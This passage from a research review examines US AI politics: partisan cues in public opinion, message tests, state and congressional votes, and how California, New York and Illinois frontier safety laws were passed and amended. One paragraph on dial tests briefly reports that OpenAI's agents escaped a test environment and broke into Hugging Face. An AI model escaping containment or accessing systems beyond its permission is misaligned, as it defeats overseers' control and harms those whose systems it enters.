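Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, tested whether people judge government experts' advice differently depending on which president the experts work under. The EPA had allowed farmers to spray citrus crops with antibiotics under Trump, then defended the policy in court under Biden with the same scientific evidence. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the same arguments to either administration. They recruited 5,566 people, all of them Democrats because the survey platform had too few Republicans.

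When the arguments came from the EPA under Biden, 28.6% of participants wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% when they came from the EPA under Trump. Participants could also share a one-dollar bonus with a nonpartisan group that opposed the spraying, and they gave away 39.4% of it in the Trump version and 34.3% in the Biden version. A few days later, the two groups showed no overall difference in how much they would pay for orange juice. Support for keeping the spraying legal was highest, at 46.9%, in a third group that had read about neither the possible risks nor the EPA's defense, so the defense evidently did not fully offset the effect of reading about the risks under either president.

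A Democrat might reasonably suspect that Trump's appointees had pressed the agency's scientists for a convenient answer, so the distrust wasn't necessarily blind party loyalty. The sample included no Republicans, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reacted the same way to Biden.

The result appears to conflict with the mask experiments, in which Republicans followed the CDC while Biden was president. The results probably differ because the mask question named only the agency, whereas Burnitt and colleagues named the president and showed his photograph. Television news is often closer to the version that names the president. When a news program they examined mentioned an agency's regulation, it also mentioned the presidential administration within the same 15 seconds in 37% of cases.

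This matters for any AI law that relies on a federal office, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to judge whether a model is dangerous. Voters in both parties might accept the center's finding if they thought it came from its engineers. They would probably divide more along party lines if they thought it came from the Trump administration, and the parties could switch sides under the next president.

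### Message tests on catastrophic risk

Campaigners have also run their own tests of what persuades people about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Its stated lesson is that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the aim was evidently to find a good argument for one side.

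In July, participants supported all six proposed interventions, including government tests, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The script relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives were not persuaded that a catastrophe was plausible.

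Between the rounds, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

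A real incident may well be more convincing than a prediction by an executive, but these tests are weak evidence for it. Engagious did not randomly assign some people to hear about the break-in and others to hear the executives. The August groups heard a script that differed in several ways, including a new argument that AI is dehumanizing and an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The document does not report the number of participants, the dial scores or the sponsor. Engagious also tested an optimistic script and found its arguments weak, but the AI industry would presumably have written a better one.

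Some smaller observations are still useful as ideas to test. Conservatives accepted particular safeguards more readily than "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, but most of the men in those groups supported a binding international agreement.

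Parties also have an interest in such tests. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that a survey by Blue Rose Research was presented as neutral opinion research although its purpose was to find the AI rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF has its own views on AI policy, but if its description is right, at least some Democrats are choosing their words about AI for electoral advantage. Such messages could create the party cues that AI has so far mostly lacked.

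### Experiments on legislators

Far fewer experiments involve the people who write AI laws than involve voters. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every US state legislator. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Two offered expert information with a fact sheet, two told a story, and two, the controls, only described the think tank. One email of each type was about economic and technological competition, and the other was about ethics. The competition story concerned rivalry with China, and the ethics story concerned the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

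Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for state legislators. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories increased it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control emails had led to engagement, about 128 of every 1,000 emails with expert information would have done so, and about 134 of every 1,000 with a story.

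Offices in states with less experience with AI policy were more likely to respond, which fits Haas's idea that uncertain officials look for expertise. But if expertise itself attracted them, the fact sheets should have done better than the stories. The control email was also easy to outperform, because a description of a think tank gives a busy legislator little reason to click. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, so this kind of outreach may miss those that need it most.

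*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators engaged equally with the ethical and economic messages regardless of their party. The experiment did not vary any party's endorsement, so this result is not evidence that legislators ignore party cues. There were few such cues in 2021. Even Schiff's later study, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which included a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan.

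Opening a link is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. It takes a few seconds, a staff member may do it, and it commits the legislator to nothing. A legislator might also read about a proposal in order to oppose it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies, so a story that gets attention may still lose votes.

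Experiments that come closer to lawmakers' decisions have mixed results. In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, expert research on the cost of proposals made legislators' beliefs more accurate and more consistent with their positions. But *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no effect of lobbying in four field experiments in two state legislatures. Zelizer described a more encouraging experiment to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills, and lawmakers took cues from their better-informed colleagues. If Congress works similarly, experts may need to convince only the few members whom others consult on AI, such as Obernolte.

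The experiments give some reason to expect that technical findings about AI would move public opinion in the same direction among Republicans and Democrats, if no divisive leader is associated with the findings. The effects would probably be a few points and might not last. There is no comparable basis for predicting how legislators would vote on AI bills. Researchers could brief a random half of a state legislature before a vote on a frontier safety bill and compare the recorded votes, but they can't randomly assign which party controls the chamber, what its leaders demand, or whether the president threatens a veto.

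## How legislators vote and what they say about AI

Evidence of legislators' views on AI comes from the bills they introduce, their votes on a few of those bills, their survey answers and their comments to reporters. This evidence can seem contradictory, because members of both parties vote for the same AI bills by large margins but sponsor different ones and describe the technology in different terms.

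### State votes up to 2022

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. For these bills, the researchers found 32 final-passage votes, in which a chamber decides whether to approve a bill. Legislators cast more than 1,700 individual votes in them.

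Two coders separately read the bills and sorted them into two groups. A bill counted as consumer protection if it aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or to promote equal opportunity, as did a Colorado bill that made state agencies disclose how they use facial recognition. The second group contained all other bills, mostly economic development measures such as a Utah program that brought universities and companies together to work on AI.

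Parinandi and colleagues modeled the probability that a legislator would vote yes, given the legislator's party, ideology, chamber and committee seats and the state's income and unemployment. The models also accounted for some states and bills having more yes votes overall. On consumer-protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for an otherwise similar Republican. On the other bills, party made no clear difference. Among legislators of the same party, more conservative members were also less likely to support consumer-protection bills. Most Republicans are more conservative than most Democrats, so the gap between a typical Democrat and a typical Republican was probably wider than 16 points.

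Even so, Republicans supported these bills most of the time. But leaders rarely schedule a final vote they expect to lose, and the 32 final votes cover fewer than a fifth of the 181 bills. If Republicans had stopped other bills in committee, these votes wouldn't show it. The 1,700 individual votes also provide less information than 1,700 independent votes would, because everyone in a chamber votes on the same bill, and one bitter fight could produce much of the party effect. Parinandi and colleagues partly checked for this by recalculating the uncertainty with votes grouped by bill, and the effects of party and ideology remained.

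Parinandi and colleagues also measured how partisan AI votes were compared with votes on other subjects. AI votes scored low at first, but by the last year of the data they scored above the average for all votes. This trend is less certain than the party effect. The formula in the article's notes, read literally, would give a straight party-line vote a score of zero, the same as a unanimous vote. That may only be a misprint, but the researchers also say they have no strong theory of why the scores rose.

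States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were somewhat more likely to enact AI laws, though the statistical evidence was weak. They were no more likely to introduce AI bills. States were less likely to enact AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because lawmakers feared seeming to favor a technology that destroys jobs. However, the inflation figure was national, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed from year to year.

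All of this evidence is early, since the data end in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parinandi called the study "already dated" in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). The consumer-protection bills covered uses of AI such as hiring, insurance and policing, and the first state frontier safety laws came three years after the data end.

### What policymakers tell researchers

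Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 for the survey in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Offices that answer an optional survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than most. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

About 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 73%, including 70% of Republicans, saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Some Republicans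 apparently wanted to start regulating now, but with measures that many Democrats would hardly call regulation.

The survey gives stronger evidence that the parties disagree on formal regulation than that they agree on whether to act now. It sampled only about 40 Democrats and 80 Republicans, so it could easily have missed a real 15-point gap on the question of acting now. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is unlikely to be due to chance.

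Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. But legislators in both parties ranked academics second of seven sources on ethical questions, and third on security and competitiveness. This is only weak support for Haas's view that officials turn to experts when they are uncertain, since legislators who answer a survey from university researchers may be unusually willing to listen to academics.

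*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of about 500 local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties halved. Officials' expectations about AI's risks and benefits did not change significantly. Many Republicans seem to have come to support regulation without becoming more worried about AI, perhaps because they were hearing more about it from constituents and colleagues. So the parties weren't moving apart everywhere in these years, though local officials can support regulation in general without ever having to vote on an AI law.

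### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff also studied AI laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022, using hearings, floor debates and votes. They proposed four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or debate that can lead legislators to divide by party:

- **Problem definition** is what supporters say is wrong. Legislators in both parties tended to accept secrecy as a problem, while claims of racial bias revived an old dispute.
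- **Policy tool** is what the law makes people do. Notifying someone that a company is using AI is a mild requirement, and a ban or a new regulator is a strong one.
- **Stakeholders** are the people and groups who take part in the debate, such as companies, civil rights groups and academics.
- **Subsystem** is the established policy area to which the bill belongs, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own interest groups and familiar arguments.

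A new technology can fit into several policy areas, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which area to present the bill under. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call this "subsystem shopping". A sponsor who expects a party fight over policing might present a bill as a rule about government technology instead.

| Law | Main requirement | Problem that supporters stressed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
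| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents about AI tools for pretrial decisions | Secrecy, after a dispute about racial bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone selects interviewees | Racial bias in hiring | A small group of Republicans opposed |
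| Colorado, 2021 | Tests and reports by insurers on their AI systems | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Several, including accuracy and bias | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, the original bill would have required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias existed or called the problem theoretical, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the tools worked. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The testimony helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about government use of AI.

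But the bail insurance industry also played a central part in drafting the Idaho bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the AI tools were part of a movement to do that more often. The unanimous vote could therefore be due to a well-chosen argument or to industry influence, and Stigler would probably have favored the second explanation.

In Illinois, agreement on regulating AI in hiring weakened over two years. A 2019 law required employers to tell applicants that AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. A Republican representative called it a good "personal protection bill", and two of the three witnesses who registered support at one House hearing represented the Chamber of Commerce. Two years later, an amendment covered employers that relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. It required them to report the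 race and ethnicity of those who applied, those who got interviews and those who were hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican defended it as a modest way to learn whether AI was treating applicants fairly. Other legislators objected to the burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans voted no in each chamber.

The amendment changed both the problem, from privacy to racial bias, and the tool, from notice to reporting, so it is unclear which change lost Republican votes. The split was modest, but it suggests that legislators agreed less in 2019 than the vote implied. Some Democrats may have seen notice as a first step, while some Republicans may have seen it as a way to endorse AI in hiring and avoid stricter rules. One Democrat warned that a notice requirement could help employers justify using a discriminatory system. Legislators who now agree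 that developers should publish safety plans may likewise split over penalties for bad ones.

The Colorado laws suggest that the strictness of a rule doesn't decide how legislators vote. The 2022 law temporarily stopped police and schools from acquiring facial recognition systems, yet it won more Republican votes than the 2021 law that made insurers test their own systems. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified on that bill. In the facial recognition debate, all six academics supported the bill, a police chiefs' association favored a pause on new systems, and only two industry witnesses opposed the bill.

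Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff credit this result partly to the academics and partly to the inclusion of schools, which kept the debate from being only about policing. The law also restricted the government and not private businesses, which may have made it easier for many conservatives to accept. There are only a handful of laws to compare, and they differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart.

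Studying only enacted laws is a more serious limitation. The study leaves out any AI bill that party conflict defeated, so it can show how legislators got around party conflict but not how often they failed to. The cases also come from the database that Parinandi and colleagues used, so the two studies partly describe the same votes.

Supporters of frontier safety rules, like supporters of the Idaho bill, can describe a new problem and start by asking for transparency. But a threatened industry backed the Idaho bill, and it is less obvious which established industry would lobby for audits of frontier models.

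### Who sponsors AI bills

*How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counts 260 AI measures in state legislatures in 2025, up to June 27. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and three had sponsors from both parties. Because Republicans hold more state legislative seats, Democratic legislators introduced, on average, roughly two and a half times as many AI bills each as Republican legislators. Most of the broad bills that would impose strict duties on developers or businesses came from Democrats, but members of both parties were interested in banning election deepfakes and AI-generated child pornography.

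The share of state AI laws that appear bipartisan depends heavily on which sponsors are counted. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 32% of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 and 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties. When Brennen counted only primary sponsors, the figures fell to 11% and 7%. Many legislators evidently add their names to a bill from the other party without helping to lead it. Bills with support from both parties may also be more likely to pass, which would raise their share among enacted laws.

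Dawson and colleagues found that 22 AI bills had passed by late June 2025, while Brennen counted 121 enacted AI laws by July 1. They used different criteria for what makes a bill about AI, so each count is useful for comparing parties or subjects within it, but the two counts are not comparable with each other.

In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) later analyzed about 385 state bills, looking for combinations of conditions that went with many or few bills. The most active states tended to have either young, Democratic-leaning populations or high incomes and Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states introduced fewer AI bills. The conditions didn't include the total number of bills each legislature introduces, so some of the difference may only reflect busier legislatures.

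Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a companion article by the same team, reports that about 39% of bills that set up institutions and procedures for governing AI had passed, compared with 16% of bills on transparency and a smaller share of bills to protect individuals. Many bills stalled even in rich states that lean Democratic. Denford and colleagues suspect that strong local technology companies resisted them, but their data don't measure lobbying.

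By 2026 the subject of a bill seemed to matter more than the party in power. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law in the first half of the year, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. In 2025 only California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In the next six months, eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones passed similar laws. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reported that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, and Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, sounded much alike on protecting children from chatbots. Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

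Frontier safety laws have passed only in states that Democrats control. Party control may explain this, but many of the developers are also in California, and too few states have passed these laws to tell which matters more. Trump's December 2025 order may have widened the difference between frontier safety and child safety, because it listed child safety among the areas in which the federal government should not override state laws. Brennen thinks this may have influenced which laws states chose to pass, though legislators would probably have been interested in chatbots anyway.

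### What members of Congress say

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, classified 256 of the 535 members of Congress as generally positive toward AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans in this group were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view.

Mathur based the groups on public statements and sponsored bills, and calls the method inherently subjective. She emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews, and 38 others sent statements. She had first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them to the mixed group after their offices called and wrote to say that the label was too simple. Without those changes, close to 70% of the Democrats would have counted as critical. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to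 make clear that the member was very positive about AI.

The Democrats who objected may have had mixed views, since members' public records were incomplete and some members had made only one strong statement. They may also have worried about donors or about seeming hostile to innovation. Republicans seemed more comfortable with a pro-AI label than Democrats were with an anti-AI one. The database leaves out more than half of Congress. Members who rarely talk about AI probably have weaker views on it, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than the members it covers.

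A member's general attitude to AI is also a poor guide to their position on individual bills. Mathur cites an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as an example of a positive position, because Lee called for easier permits for AI infrastructure. But Lee also cosponsors the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and eight of its twelve cosponsors are Democrats. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have also proposed requiring frontier developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before release. That is stricter than the disclosure duties in most Democratic proposals.

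Earlier congressional bills give a different picture of the parties. Heonuk Ha, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Niskanen Center that Democrats sponsored about 70% of 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024. He scored the bills' summaries using a list of positive and negative words, and found that Democrats' bills described AI more favorably than Republicans' did. The parties may have switched positions since then, or the two methods may measure different things. For example, a bill to fund AI in hospitals would sound favorable even if its sponsor were a critic of the industry.

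The NOTUS results are broadly consistent with Carmines and Stimson's theory that politicians divide before voters do. In 2026, majorities of voters in both parties still favored AI rules, while members of Congress were increasingly taking positions along party lines. But Mathur classified members only once. Several members told her that Congress had been less divided a few years earlier, though repeating the classification would give stronger evidence of a trend.

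### How divided parties produce near-unanimous votes

In 2025 the House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The law is so narrow that a member who opposes regulating AI developers can vote for it without abandoning that position. A lopsided vote can also follow a close decision. The Senate voted 99–1 that year against a ban on state AI laws, after a few Republicans and a united Democratic Party had already settled the outcome, according to San Jose Inside's *California AI Rules Safe after Senate Strips Moratorium from Budget Bill*.

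Party leaders also decide which bills get a vote. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI developers could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called on Congress to act immediately. Yet WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in the existing bipartisan proposals. Republicans disagreed among themselves, and Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber in November. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking leaders for a vote on their bill.

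Disagreements within a party can disappear from the voting record in the same way. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split in June between Democrats who favored compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules, and says a leading House Democrat had undercut the bipartisan draft. No recorded vote shows how many Democrats were on each side. If leaders mostly hold votes on bills that nearly everyone supports, the record will make Congress look more united on AI than it is.

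Sponsoring a bill also differs from voting on one, because the sponsor chooses what the bill says, while other members can only compare it with existing law. Suppose AI rules range in strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10. A typical Republican prefers a 3 and a typical Democrat an 8, and each votes for whichever option is closer to that preference. They would sponsor very different bills, but if no rules exist, both will vote for a bill at 4. If a later bill would raise the level from 4 to 7, the Democrat will vote yes and the Republican no. This is roughly what happened in Illinois, where a mild first law passed easily and a stricter amendment lost some Republican votes.

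Strict state laws can make preemption more attractive to Republicans, as Krehbiel's theory suggests, but they can also make it less attractive to Democrats. Suppose states already have rules at 6 on the same scale, and a federal bill would replace them with rules at 4. The Republican will vote yes and the Democrat no, even though both would have supported the same bill if the states had done nothing. Real legislators also care about uniform rules, their leaders' wishes and who gets the credit, so their votes won't follow the scale exactly.

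## How California, New York and other states passed or dropped frontier safety laws

The California and New York legislatures each passed a strict frontier AI bill, but both states ended up with milder laws. Democrats controlled both chambers in each state, and the governors who insisted on the milder versions were also Democrats. Illinois then adopted stronger audit rules than either state. In Utah, which Republicans control, a bill much like California's law stalled after the White House objected.

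### SB 1047 divided scientists and Democrats

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would have required developers, before training a model, to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost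 of the computation used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

SB 1047 differs most clearly from the laws that followed in its ban on release. Under the bill, a developer that described its precautions honestly could still have broken the law if those precautions weren't good enough.

AI scientists publicly disagreed about the bill in 2024, at least partly over the remedy it proposed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it, arguing in Fortune that it would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models and would hurt open-source and academic research. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, backed the bill, and a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the center's director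 calling one floor vote a "landmark moment for AI safety".

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener made several of them, such as dropping a planned regulatory division and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

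Some of the most prominent opposition came from Wiener's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight Democratic members of Congress from California told Newsom they would support a veto. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. These objections can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The two bills differ much more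 in what they require than in whom they cover. Newsom could apparently accept requiring the largest developers to disclose their precautions, but not a ban on release with penalties that grew with the cost of the model.

### What California did with its experts' advice

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group to write a report on frontier AI policy. Its leaders were Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had just campaigned against SB 1047, so the group was unlikely to recommend passing it again. Newsom therefore had some influence over the group's advice before that advice could affect the law, though this doesn't discredit it.

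The group's final report, published in June 2025, advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safeguards, and compared nondisclosure to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about cancer. It also favored incident reports, independent evaluation and wider whistleblower protection, because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

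Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and called for a public computing cluster for researchers. He added safety plans and incident reports after the working group finished. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits to carry out the group's advice on third-party assessments. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

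CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows that amendments in early September deleted the audit requirement less than two months after it was added. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep their risk assessments for internal models confidential. The committee's September analysis attributes all these changes to "opposition concerns". In a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the changes with stakeholders, including Newsom's administration.

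| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Avoid thresholds based on company size, and make thresholds easy to update | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety measures | Required safeguards and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Disclosure of risks and safeguards | Publish a plan and follow it |
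| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent evaluation | No audit, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations | Consider protecting good-faith reports of risks that break no law | Protection for safety staff who report violations or catastrophic dangers |
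| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | — | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 covers nearly every subject the working group raised, but its duties are often weaker than the group's advice implied. For example, the group wanted a way to update the definitions as the technology changed. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update them by regulation, but the enacted law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

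SB 53 places its heavier duties only on companies above a revenue threshold, which went against both the working group and the industry. The working group had warned that small companies can build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, quoted this warning when they opposed the bill and asked for a law based on the risk of the model. That would have extended the heavier duties to smaller competitors of the large companies these groups represent. Legislators kept the threshold, probably because many had heard in 2024 that regulation would crush startups.

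The same groups called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They would stay opposed unless the legislature amended the bill again. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that the required plans and reports would formalize what it and several competitors already did and would stop a company from cutting back on safety to get ahead. It contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that met federal or European standards as complying with state law. SB 53 partly does this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent or stricter federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

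The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7. The California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) shows 55 Democrats and four Republicans in favor and seven Republicans against. Nine other Republicans and five Democrats did not vote. All nine Republicans had voted on a gambling bill immediately before, so they were probably in the chamber and preferred not to take a side. A California bill needs a majority of the whole chamber, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

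In May 2025 the state Senate passed the early version of SB 53 by 37–0, with all ten Republicans in favor (California Senate, 2025). It approved the final version 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had voted for the bill four months earlier. Much like the Illinois hiring law, SB 53 passed easily when it required little and lost votes once legislators added duties for companies. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

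### New York's governor started from California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored the act. Bores's later campaign for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry. The act was stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same amounts for a $100 million training run.

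New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to amend it early the next year, and Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. City & State New York (2025) reported that her opening offer copied SB 53 nearly word for word. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she also reportedly threatened to veto the act if legislators refused. After a stalemate, the two sides compromised, and she signed the act on December 19, about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She signed the promised amendments on March 27, 2026.

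The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act identifies large developers by revenue above $500 million, as California does, instead of by their spending on computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the resulting group as narrower. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new office, within the Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that developers must disclose who owns them, which California does not require.

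Hochul said the act imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that she proposed her changes after the technology industry had lobbied against the bill. Both accounts may be true, since companies can reasonably complain about a vague duty. But if vagueness had been the only problem, Hochul could have asked for clearer definitions without reducing the penalties so much.

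The California negotiations therefore affected New York's law too. California had made concessions to win over opponents and its governor, and Hochul used the resulting text as her first offer. The similarity between the two laws is weak evidence that experts in both states reached the same conclusions, because Hochul copied California's text. The copying helped developers, who could meet much of New York's law with documents they had already written for California.

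### Illinois restored the audits

Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to require yearly independent audits. It builds on the California and New York laws, and legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that it strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and stops cities and counties from regulating AI, whereas SB 53 blocks only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

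NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own standards. The auditor does not have to judge whether those standards are good enough, so a developer that promises only to "consider" testing new models for help with biological weapons might pass without running any tests, while one that promises to test every new model could fail if it skips one. Journalists and competitors can criticize weak standards because the company must publish its plan.

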